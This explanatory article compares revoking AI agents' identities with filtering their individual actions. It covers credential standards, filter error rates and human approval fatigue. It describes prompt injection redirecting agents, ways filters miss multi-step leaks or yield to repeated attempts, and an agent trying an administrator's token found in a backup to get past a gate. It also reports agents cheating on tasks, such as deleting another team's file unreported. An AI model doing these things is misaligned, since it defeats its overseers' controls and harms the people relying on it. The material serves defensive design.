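# Sanctioning AI agents by revoking their identity or by blocking their actions

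## What it means to sanction an agent through its identity

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, accounts or payments. Agents book travel, buy supplies, answer customers and change computer code, usually on behalf of a person or an organisation. They deal with websites, banks and other agents whose owners may know nothing about them. Those owners can protect themselves in two ways. With action-level filtering, a service judges each proposed action and allows or blocks it, regardless of which agent proposed it. Under an identity-level sanction, an agent that misbehaves loses the identity by which services recognise it. Banks use both methods with payment cards when they screen transactions and cancel cards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists traceable identity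 among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

Suppose a wholesale company runs 200 purchasing agents, each of which orders a few products through suppliers' websites. One of them starts to place fraudulent orders, charging goods to somebody else's account. A supplier with a filter checks each order against the account holder's details, the usual quantities and the delivery address, and refuses orders that fail. The agent remains a customer, and the supplier checks its next order the same way. A supplier that relies on identity instead reports the agent to the body that vouched for it. Once that body withdraws its backing, services refuse everything the agent sends, including honest orders. The refusal can shut out that one agent, all 200 or the whole company, depending on what the identity represents.

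An agent's valid identity is weak evidence that any particular action it takes is allowed. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent with permission to issue refunds up to a set amount. A check of its permissions will pass any refund below the limit, including one that needed a manager's approval or was issued while the company had suspended refunds.

### Agents, instances and credentials

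The company in the example is the principal, the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. Its 200 agents may all be copies of one program, but each running copy has its own user, history and tools, so each is a separate instance. An identifier is a string that refers to one agent, instance or principal, like a serial number. Anyone can copy a string, so an agent also needs a credential, which is a token, key or certificate that it uses to prove its identity or permissions. The issuer grants the credential and can revoke it, which means declaring it invalid before it expires. A relying service is a website, program interface or other agent that checks the credential before it deals with the agent.

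*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed proposal for identifying running copies, or instances, of an AI system. It defines an ID as a container for an identifier and for attributes, meaning any information that could help others decide how to deal with the instance. It assigns IDs to instances because two copies of the same system can behave quite differently if their users give them different instructions, an attacker hijacks one of them, or one malfunctions. The paper sketches an identifier with one part common to all instances of a system and another unique to the instance. The ID also links to a description of the system, a database of incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

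A supplier can already cut off a misbehaving agent by revoking the access token that the supplier issued. But as Chan and colleagues point out, the agent can still go to new services, and the token does not identify it to anyone else. A common ID would let several suppliers complain about the same instance. The deployer, the organisation that runs the system for its users, could then see that the complaints concern one agent, investigate and shut it down.

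The links between IDs matter when an agent delegates. In another of the paper's scenarios, a user's agent creates many sub-agents that make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each caller's ID, and investigators follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The paper claims only a modest gain, since police could probably trace the internet addresses instead, though more slowly.

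All of this depends on the ID being genuine. An attacker might alter an ID in transit, forge one in an issuer's name, or attach a real ID to a different instance. In the last case, a fraudster could order goods under the ID of one of the company's honest purchasing agents, and the honest agent would be sanctioned for it.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) includes such IDs in a wider set of shared systems, outside the agents themselves, that attribute actions to agents and people, shape how agents interact, and detect and remedy harm. It lists "enabling targeted action against particular agents" as one use of an ID, and compares these IDs to the process IDs that let an operating system's administrator monitor or restrict one running program. The scheme also includes oversight layers, which watch an agent's actions and let a person or a trusted program reject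 one, so it treats filters and identities as complements. Both papers propose designs and report no tests. The 2024 paper recommends only limited experiments, in which agents without IDs could still use services, perhaps at a slower rate.

### The sanction cycle

A sanction through identity begins before any misconduct, when an issuer binds an identity to the agent. In Chan and colleagues' 2025 scheme, this means authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to the agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only when somebody has a legal claim. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) would also record the agent's owner, its permitted tools and its right to create sub-agents.

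Next, somebody has to observe the conduct and attribute it to the right agent. How much they can attribute depends on where the system keeps records. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a study of a national identity layer in China, calls the set of actions that leave a verified record tied to an agent the "accountability surface". A service might check identity once per session, at every call or on every message. More detailed records make more actions traceable and also let the service follow everything the agent does there over time.

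Most offences can go unpunished even when every action is recorded. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, simulated a town of ten agents, all using the same Grok model, that could steal, intimidate, punch and burn down buildings. Victims and witnesses could report a crime from anywhere, and the offender was penalised if the report counted as proven. With a signed record of every action, 92% of reports were proven, but agents reported only about one crime in three, so 36 of 118 crimes (31%) ended in a sanction. When proof depended on witnesses, 21 of 154 crimes (14%) did, though the experimenters had set the odds of proof in that case themselves, using Australian police figures. In an earlier trial, they signed every action but penalised no one, and crime stayed near the level of a town without signatures.

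Someone must then decide whether to revoke, and how much. *Authorization Architectures* includes leaked credentials, abnormal call patterns and detected hijacking among its triggers, and it distinguishes suspending an agent from retiring it. Suspension would let the wholesale company's issuer halt the suspect agent while investigating the orders. *VERA* (2026) argues for withdrawing only the grant of authority that went wrong. If two departments had each authorised the purchasing agent and one withdrew its authorisation, the agent could keep working for the other.

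An honest judge matters as much as good evidence. In a further trial, Hyland-Wood and colleagues divided the agents among three organisations and scripted the one that hosted the town to cheat. The host upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents and none of the 42 complaints about real crimes. When each organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same cheating produced no false convictions. Two of the three authors designed the protocol behind that record, and the agents had no way to attack it.

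After the decision, the issuer revokes the credential, and the revocation has to reach the relying services. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes an architecture in which revocation also invalidates every credential derived from the revoked one, so the agent's sub-agents lose their authority too. But a revoked credential fails only when somebody checks it. In the Chinese design, that happens at the next verified call, and services that don't require proof of identity may keep accepting calls. The exposure window is the time between the misconduct and when relying services refuse the credential. A long window can also harm the principal, because at common law a company that has presented an agent as authorised stays bound to a supplier who deals with the agent in good faith and has had no notice of the revocation.

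The last step is to prevent the agent from returning. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that a revoked agent may keep its registration and trusted connections, and recommends removing its identity and entitlements completely. *Authorization Architectures* separates revocation from deletion to preserve the audit record. An issuer can satisfy both by deleting the agent's permissions and keeping its history. It will need that history to recognise an offender who applies again under another name, which is known as whitewashing.

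### What exclusion does

Exclusion removes access, it deters, and it warns others. The three effects can come apart.

Removing an agent's access works whatever its motives, for as long as services refuse it. The agent may be committing fraud deliberately, or it may have broken down or fallen under an attacker's control. Revoking an identity also warns third parties. A supplier that has never dealt with a purchasing agent can turn it away because of what happened with another supplier, provided that both suppliers recognise the same identifier. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds reform to these effects, since a sanction can give an agent feedback to learn from.

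Deterrence is harder, because it requires someone who foresees the sanction and wants to avoid it. That may be the principal, since a company that stands to lose access for all 200 agents has a reason to supervise each of them. Whether the agent itself can be deterred is disputed. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that capable agents pursue goals and will therefore refrain from conduct if the penalty sets those goals back. They illustrate the limits of this with twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna is blamed whenever either does wrong. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not restrain her. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, punishing just one will not work either, and Anna will gladly confess to what Betty did. A fleet of copies working towards one purchasing target is much like the second pair, because revoking one copy barely sets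 back their common goal.

In the simulated town, one agent, Anchor, had a profile telling it to "manufacture productive conflict", and it received 54 of the 57 sanctions in the trial where agents could report from anywhere. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. In its written reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict, so the penalty did not set back its goal, as Arbel and colleagues would predict. The other nine agents committed 28 crimes when proof was uncertain and 11 when it was certain. Their prompts also told them which regime they lived under, so being told may have restrained them as much as the proof did. This evidence comes from ten short runs of a single model. The runs also tested deterrence without removal, since the penalty took away points that affected an agent's pay but left Anchor in town. If the town had shut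 Anchor out, its indifference to punishment would have mattered much less.

### A revoked program can keep running

Revoking an agent's identity changes how others treat it, but the program keeps running, with its instructions, memory and tools intact, until somebody who controls the computer stops it. A deployer can do that, but a user who runs an agent on private hardware has no deployer, and Chan and colleagues left open how IDs would work in that case. Revocation also doesn't cancel the fraudulent orders already on their way to the warehouse.

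A person banned from a shop keeps the same face and acquaintances, which are hard to change. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* calls this difficulty "identity friction" and notes that software has almost none, because a sanctioned agent may be able to clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company start a new one to escape its debts. Links between IDs help only partly, because a user can paste the old instance's inputs into a new one by hand, and the deployer's records won't show a connection between the two.

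Copying also makes it harder to know whether revoking one agent is enough. If the fraud came from a flaw in the program, the remaining 199 agents have the same flaw, and revoking one does not remove the danger. If it came from a malicious web page that only one agent read, the other 199 are unaffected. A supplier usually cannot tell from the orders which of these happened.

### Four measures of scale

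A claim that a method "scales" can be about its enforcement cost, the harm it lets through, the innocent parties it affects, or its coverage, meaning the share of agents and services it reaches. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In a hypothetical example, each of the wholesale company's 200 agents places 50 orders a day, and all 50 from the one bad agent are fraudulent. The filter misses one fraudulent order in ten and wrongly blocks one honest order in a hundred. Revocation takes effect after two days.

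| | Filter on every order | Revoking the one agent | Revoking the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement cost | 10,000 judgements a day | One investigation, and a credential check on each order | The same |
| Harm let through | 5 fraudulent orders a day, indefinitely | 100 fraudulent orders, then none | 100 fraudulent orders, then none |
| Innocent parties hit | About 100 honest orders a day | None, if the attribution is right | 9,950 honest orders a day |

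On these numbers, the filter has let through as much fraud as revocation after 20 days, and more from then on. Using both would let through 10 fraudulent orders in all. The figures in the middle column hold only if the agent cannot return after its identity is revoked. If it could return at once under a new name, and each new name lasted two days, revocation alone would stop none of the 50 fraudulent orders a day.

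The table leaves out coverage because it depends on what other people adopt. Chan and colleagues note that an oversight layer is useful to whoever installs it, even if few others do, while an agent ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. This difference grows as agents deal with more parties outside their own organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, shared environments in which several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. The wholesale company can switch off any of its own 200 agents, but a supplier on the open internet meets agents from issuers it has never heard of and agents with no issuer.

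## How filtering individual actions works

An action filter checks an agent's actions before they take effect. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) specifies in detail what such a filter must do but reports no tests of one. Errico assumes the agent may be compromised, because agents read web pages, emails and documents from strangers. Some of these contain planted instructions that redirect the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. A check outside the agent can still work after an attacker has hijacked the agent.

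### One order, step by step

Suppose an employee of the wholesale company asks a purchasing agent to reorder printer paper. While comparing prices, the agent reads a web page with planted instructions. It then tries to order twelve laptops for delivery to an address the company has never used.

The filter intercepts the order before it reaches the supplier. In Errico's design, it records the tool, the operation, details such as the product and address, the identities behind the request, the time and the context. The information available to the filter depends on where it runs. Inside the agent's own program, it has access to the employee's request and the agent's reasoning, but careless installation can leave some actions unchecked. A filter in a network gateway is harder to bypass but has no access to the reasoning. A filter in the core of the operating system is the hardest to bypass, but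 it can detect only a network connection, not that the order is for laptops. If another company hosts the agent, the customer depends on that company to provide a place to connect a filter.

The filter then gathers context. After each action it extends a running record of the session:

C_n = C_(n−1) ∪ {a_n, o_n, δ_n}

The filter takes the earlier record, C_(n−1), and adds the agent's latest action (a_n), whatever that action returned (o_n) and any signals the filter works out for itself (δ_n), such as how sensitive the data is. The result is the new record, C_n. One optional signal is the distance between an action and the original request. Software turns the action and the request into lists of numbers that represent their meanings, then calculates 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two lists. An order for paper should score close to 0. Errico prescribes no threshold, and this signal alone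 might not catch the laptops, since offices buy both paper and laptops.

Fixed rules come next. They forbid some actions, such as deleting a company's main database, whatever the context, so a planted story can't change the result. The laptop order breaks none of these rules, because the agent is allowed to buy laptops.

The remaining step is to judge the action in context. In one of Errico's examples, an agent may read customer records and send email, but emailing an outside address straight after reading the records looks like a leak. In another, deleting records is normally off limits, but it may be fine if the user has just asked the agent to clear out test data. Here, the employee asked for paper and the address is new, so the order should fail.

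In Errico's design, the filter can allow an action, block it, change its details, pause it for a person's approval, or defer it until more information arrives. If a deferred action runs out of time, the filter refuses it by default. Actions that depend on a deferred one also wait, and once too many are waiting, the filter refuses new ones. The filter signs a record of each action, its context, the decision and the outcome. The company could later use that record as evidence if it asked an issuer to revoke the agent's credential.

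### Filters in use

The best-documented filters check the actions of coding agents, which run commands on a programmer's computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes the filter for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The agent can read files and make edits inside the project without review. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block them. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. It then assesses the flagged actions again, more slowly and with written reasoning. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, which might sway the classifier, and its tools' output, which might contain planted instructions.

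OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works mostly inside a sandbox, an enclosed area where a program can do little damage to anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews only the actions that would leave the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

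### Recall and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a filter separates harmful actions from harmless ones:

recall = harmful actions blocked ÷ all harmful actions

false-alarm rate = harmless actions blocked ÷ all harmless actions

The supplier's filter in the earlier example missed one fraudulent order in ten and blocked one honest order in a hundred, so its recall was 90% and its false-alarm rate was 1%. Improving one usually worsens the other. The first stage of Anthropic's classifier missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

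When harmful actions are rare, even a low false-alarm rate means that most blocks are mistakes. If 100 of 100,000 actions were harmful, the filter, at Anthropic's final rates, would stop 83 of them and also block about 400 harmless actions, so five in six blocks would be wrong.

Most published error rates come from the companies that make the filters. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested Claude Code's filter in 128 scenarios, with requests that deliberately left the target or scope unclear. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives later results, including a test with attacks written by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company.

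| Filter and test | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, real sessions of Anthropic employees (March 2026) | 83% of 52 actions | 0.4% of 10,000 actions |
| Claude Code, artificial attempts to leak data (March 2026) | 94.3% of 1,000 | Not reported |
| Claude Code, independent test with ambiguous requests (April 2026) | 19.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
| Claude Code, dangerous commands shown to paid testers (August 2026) | 89% of 1,053 | Not reported |
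| Claude Code, Apollo Research's attacks after improvements (August 2026) | 93% | Not reported |
| Codex, artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions (April 2026) | 90.3% | 0.9% of actions that users had approved |
| Codex, artificial prompt injections (April 2026) | 99.3% | Not reported |

The gap between 83% and 19% comes mostly from how the classifier judges permission. Anthropic reviewed its classifier's misses and found that it had usually recognised the danger but had misread something the user said as consent. Ambiguous requests make that mistake more likely. Part of the gap comes from actions that skip the classifier, such as edits inside the project, but Ji and colleagues found that it still missed 70.3% of the actions that should have reached it. Anthropic has strengthened the filter since then. Its 83% figure is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could easily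 be ten points higher or lower.

None of these tests involved a supplier judging a stranger's agent. The filters could compare each action with the user's instructions, whereas a supplier usually has only the order. A supplier using the same technology would probably do worse than the table shows, except where fraud leaves clear traces in the order.

Filters that require more judgement take longer. Errico estimates less than a millisecond for fixed rules, and tens to hundreds of milliseconds to measure how far an action is from the request. A language model is slower than either, but faster than a person. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured a median of 3.2 seconds for a language model to approve or block a command, at a cost of about two cents per task. Their system also tries each command in a sandbox first, which added about half a second to each allowed command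 and a second and a half to each blocked one.

### Why human approval wears out

Asking a person to approve doubtful actions works badly when the requests are frequent. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US standards institute, warns that relying too heavily on human approval creates "a severe risk of consent fatigue". It compares the problem to a known attack on logins, in which an intruder triggers repeated confirmation requests until the account's owner taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that asks too often trains its user to approve requests just to end them, even without an attacker. The approval then no longer shows that anyone accepted responsibility for the action.

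Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code's users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August that they approved 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so these figures alone don't prove that users were careless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, which suggests that they do push back when a question seems worth their attention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, likewise cautions against reading repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, because they may come from habit or pressure to deliver.

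Anthropic directly tested whether people pay attention to approval prompts by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, and the testers refused only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so requiring their approval as well would have stopped almost no additional commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers also had no projects of their own to lose, so developers at work may be more careful.

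Many people turn off the prompts that ask them to approve an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files, so the user could not make an informed choice.

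But fewer prompts do not necessarily produce better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of the seven excessive actions. In a second group, a model screened the actions first and correctly referred all seven to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. A third group wrote standing rules in advance. They mostly chose "ask me", faced 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, and approved 67% of the excessive actions that reached them. People also judged actions by how useful they seemed. In the group that decided on each action separately, 88% let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport,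 while 32% let it buy a $25 lounge pass.

People approve fewer unsafe actions when the approval prompt gives them more context, but they take longer to decide. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests. With an ordinary prompt, volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests and took a median of 16 seconds per decision. A display that connected each request to the user's instructions and the agent's earlier steps reduced unsafe approvals to 24% but raised the median time to 33 seconds. A plain chronological log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from the information itself. Each volunteer made only 12 decisions, too few to show whether the benefit would last through a working day.

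### What a filter does well

A filter can stop an agent's first harmful act, while revocation can only follow misconduct. This matters most when one action can do great damage. Anthropic reports that its filter stopped an agent from shutting down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and blocked queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress. Revoking the agent's credential afterwards would not have restored the work.

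Filters also work on agents that nobody has identified. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested coding agents with a gate that refused destructive operations. One agent tried a forbidden operation with every credential it could find, including an administrator's token from a backup file, and the gate refused it seven times. An identity check alone might have accepted the administrator's token. Errico's specification requires a filter to deny or flag any action without a verifiable identity, which is stricter than it needs to be. That rule suits a company governing its own agents better than a shop open to the public.

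Finally, a mistaken block usually affects only one action. Anthropic's classifier gives the agent a reason for each refusal, and the agent can look for another route, so a false alarm generally leads to one retry. If a supplier wrongly refuses one order for paper, the wholesale company can correct it or telephone, but every order stops if an issuer wrongly revokes the agent's credential.

### Where filtering falls short

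Some harm is visible only across several actions. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and several steps later the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted and the recipient is approved, so a filter that examines only this request will pass it.

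A filter that keeps a record of earlier actions can do better. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the monitor could also block actions, the share of runs in which one agent caused the harmful effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. But the monitor had a complete record of the agent's work. If a fraudster places one small order with each of forty suppliers, each supplier's filter can check only a single ordinary order. Errico lists keeping a coherent record across several agents as an unsolved problem.

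Even a single action can be impossible to judge from its text. Wu and colleagues give the example of a standard command that clears away temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another because of that project's settings. They built pairs of tasks with identical requests and commands, where only one task in each pair contained a hidden danger. With Claude Code's filter, using another company's model as the judge, harm still occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks. With the researchers' own system, which runs each command in a sandbox and examines the result, that figure fell to 6.9%, and the system wrongly blocked 2% of the harmless tasks. A purchase can't be tested this way, because nobody can place an order with a real supplier and then undo it.

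The text can also omit whether an action is authorised, as with the refund that needed a manager's approval. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tested filtering models on the same operations with different authorisations. In one set of 24 pairs of cases, the weakest model judged both cases correctly in only 4 pairs and the best in 23, so a good model can use authorisation information if given it.

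Repeated attempts are a problem because a refusal by itself carries no penalty. If a filter misses a share m of harmful actions and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − m)^n. With a miss rate of 17%, that chance is 43% after three attempts and 84% after ten. Real attempts are not independent. Repeating an identical request may get the same answer every time, while an agent that learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent continued by another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

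Both coding agents therefore limit how many refusals they allow before stopping: Claude Code turns to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and Codex halts after repeated denials. Such a limit is already a small sanction on identity, because the system has to link the earlier attempts to the same agent. This is easy within one session on one computer, but a supplier on the open internet can count how often it has refused an agent only if it recognises the agent when it returns.

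The work of filtering also grows with every action, including those of agents that have failed many times before. Codex avoids most of this work by keeping about 93% of actions in a sandbox, where they need no review. Agents that buy, pay and send messages can do less in a sandbox because their actions are meant to affect somebody else.

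## What an agent's credential is attached to

When an agent returns, a supplier recognises whatever the agent's credential is attached to, which may be a secret key, one running copy, a model, a company or a machine. That choice determines how many agents a revocation shuts out and how soon the offender can return.

### From registration to the first order

Suppose the wholesale company sets up a new purchasing agent. It first registers the agent with an issuer, which could be the company's own identity service. The issuer records the agent's identifier, its owner and what it is allowed to do.

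The agent then has to prove that it is the one on the register. Its software generates a pair of keys, which are two long, mathematically linked numbers. The agent keeps the private key secret and gives the issuer the public key. The issuer then checks that the agent holds the private key, a step called proof of possession. It sends the agent a random number, the agent signs the number with the private key, and the issuer verifies the signature with the public key. Nobody can produce that signature without the private key, and because the number is new each time, an old signature can't be reused.

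Next, the issuer gives the agent a token, which is a short signed message containing the agent's identifier, the company it acts for, the services that should accept the token, an expiry time and a scope (the list of permitted actions). A narrow scope might allow only orders of office supplies up to $500 from one supplier.

When the agent orders paper, the supplier checks the issuer's signature, the expiry time and whether the order falls within the scope. With a bearer token, the supplier checks nothing else, so anyone who copies the token can use it. A safer token contains the agent's public key, and the agent signs every request. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 standards, papers and industry reports, describes tokens of this kind where each signature covers the request's address and time. A thief who finds such a token in a log can't place a new order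 with it. But a revoked token will still pass all of these checks if the supplier doesn't know about the revocation.

### Credentials in use in late 2026

OAuth is the standard behind the screens where a user lets one app read another app's calendar. The user agrees once, and the app receives a token with a limited scope. OAuth is mature and widely used, and MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to tools, supports it. But OAuth is designed for cases where a person is present to consent and one program then deals with one service. Agents often act hours after anyone last looked at a screen, and they pass work on to other agents.

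SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) identifies a workload, which is a program running on an organisation's servers. Before issuing a credential, SPIFFE's software checks the account the program runs under, a digital fingerprint of its files, and the cloud machine that hosts it. A rogue program on the same server therefore can't obtain another program's credential just by requesting it. The payments company Block uses SPIFFE and OAuth together in production, according to Otsuka and colleagues. A draft standard for combining the two for agents was still incomplete in April 2026, when its security section read "TODO Security".

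A SPIFFE credential is often a certificate, a file in which an authority vouches that a public key belongs to a certain name. Browsers use certificates to check that they have reached the right website. SPIFFE certificates expire quickly, and the software replaces them automatically.

These methods work best where one organisation controls the agents. Web Bot Auth is an attempt to identify strangers' agents on the open internet. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how it works. An agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address, and each request from the agent includes that address, a signature and an expiry time. The supplier fetches the keys, checks the signature and stores the keys for later requests. The supplier needs no earlier dealings with the operator, and no outside issuer has to approve the operator. Because the web address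 is the identifier, an operator can change its keys and stay recognisable. A supplier can also block the web address, as it might block an IP address today.

In its simplest form, a signature under this scheme covers the name of the site but not the page or the contents of the request. Anyone who observes one request could therefore reuse its signature for a different request to the same site until the signature expires. The draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. An operator can extend the signature to the contents of an order, but the draft does not require this. The draft also defines no way to handle revocation. It is meant to help honest operators be recognised, and it contains nothing to stop a dishonest one from abandoning its address and setting up another.

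A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, but it is not yet a standard. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), a competing proposal, would let websites limit automated traffic without linking a request to a particular sender. That would protect privacy, but a supplier could not tell which sender had placed a fraudulent order.

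The US standards institute, NIST, is working on the same problem for companies. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asked how a company might identify its agents and what information each identity should include. NIST plans to demonstrate how existing standards apply to agents. In August, it reported that OAuth and SPIFFE already give companies a starting point, but that agents that shop for consumers pose a harder problem. A shop has little or no control over a customer's agent and may struggle to distinguish it from the customer. Work on credentials that would link such an agent to its user is at an early stage.

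The meaning of an identifier is still unsettled. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports from the IETF's meeting in San Francisco that engineers have often failed to distinguish the identity of a piece of software from that of one running copy. An OAuth identifier can refer to either.

### Six levels of binding

The table compares six things to which an issuer can attach an agent's identity. The last column assumes that the offender wants to return.

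| Identity attached to | What revocation removes | Who else is hit | How easily the offender replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A key | Every request signed with that key | Any honest agent that shares the key | In under a second, unless an issuer must approve the new key |
| An instance | One running copy | Nobody, if the attribution is right, except sub-agents whose authority came from it | By starting another copy, unless the issuer refuses to register it |
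| A model version | Every agent known to run on that model | Every honest user of the model | By switching to another model, often by changing one setting |
| A hosting company | Every agent that the company runs for its customers | All the other customers | By moving to another host or a private computer |
| A legal person | Every agent that acts for that person or company | The principal's honest agents and whoever relies on them | By forming a new company or borrowing somebody's name |
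| A piece of hardware | Every agent on that machine | Other customers who share the machine | By renting or buying another machine |

Revoking a key is the right remedy when the key has been stolen, because the honest agent gets a new key and the stolen one stops working. Revocation achieves almost nothing against a dishonest owner, who can publish a new key at the same address under Web Bot Auth. A supplier needs to block the address instead.

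An instance is the most precise target and suits cases where a malicious web page has hijacked an agent. But many data centres automatically restart a stopped program. Under SPIFFE, the new copy has the same files and account as the old one, so it passes the same inspection and receives a new credential unless somebody changes the register. Copies that match the same register entry can also share a name, so the wholesale company would have to register each of its 200 purchasing agents separately to sanction only one.

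Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's identity service, offers an intermediate level. An agent's identity there has no credential of its own. Each agent is created from a "blueprint", a parent record whose credential is used to obtain tokens for all of its agents. An administrator can disable one agent and leave the others running, or disable the blueprint to stop them all, which is useful when they share a flaw. However, a thief who obtains the blueprint's credential can act as any of its agents.

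#### Revoking a model

Sanctioning a whole model version makes sense only if models behave differently, and they seem to differ a lot. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It tested 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

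At those rates, a service that refused Gemini 3.8 Flash would avoid 628 cheating runs in every thousand and lose 372 honest ones, while refusing GPT-6.2 Astra would avoid 8 and lose 992. A ban on the worst model might therefore be justified, but one agent's bad conduct is a poor reason to exclude all the others running on the best model. The developer's name is too coarse a guide, because Gemini 4 Hydrogen, another of Google's recent models, cheated in 18.6% of runs, more than twice as often as Neon.

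These rates do not predict how many purchasing agents would commit fraud, and they depend on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute found a much narrower range when it gave older models computer-security challenges and counted any action outside the rules as cheating. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of 475 runs and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%. On those figures, a supplier would gain little by refusing one model and accepting the other.

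A ban on a model is also difficult to enforce, because a supplier receives an order and cannot inspect the model that produced it. One proposal puts a digital fingerprint of the model in the agent's identity record, so that any change to the model invalidates the identity. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, object that the fingerprint is only a label that an outside issuer has approved. An operator could register an approved model, build up a good record and then secretly run another. SPIFFE would not reveal the swap either, since it checks which program is running and on what machine, not which model the program uses. Ramil and colleagues also propose comparing the agent's behaviour over time with a recorded profile. That could expose a crude substitution, but a model that behaved normally would match the profile until it committed fraud.

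#### Revoking a company or a machine

Web Bot Auth mostly identifies the company that provides an agent, because the provider owns the keys. If one customer of a large provider places fraudulent orders, a supplier that blocks the provider's address turns away every other customer too. The provider can usually tell its own customers apart, so if the supplier complains, the provider may be able to remove the offender without affecting the others. This works only if the provider investigates, and the threat of a block gives it a reason to.

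A legal person is a human being or an organisation that can own property and be sued. It is the hardest of the six to replace, because a new company takes money and time to set up. A sanction at this level is the most likely to deter, but a mistaken one also does the most damage. If the wholesale company lost its standing because of one hijacked agent, all 200 of its agents would stop buying. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) describes efforts to connect agents to verified people and companies by groups including GLEIF, the foundation that oversees a worldwide system of company identifiers. A supplier must know that the wholesale company exists and that it authorised this particular agent to buy, which is harder to establish.

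Hardware can make a credential difficult to copy. Some processors contain a trusted execution environment, an area isolated even from the machine's owner. It can produce signed evidence of exactly which program is running inside it. A private key created there can also be kept there, so that copying the agent's files to another computer does not copy the key. But as Otsuka and colleagues point out, an operator can run the same program in trusted execution environments on many machines, so this makes cloning harder without ruling it out. Hardware checks are also still optional in practice. Jadhav (2026), in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*, describes a platform announced in September that controls agents through software and offers hardware monitoring as an extra.

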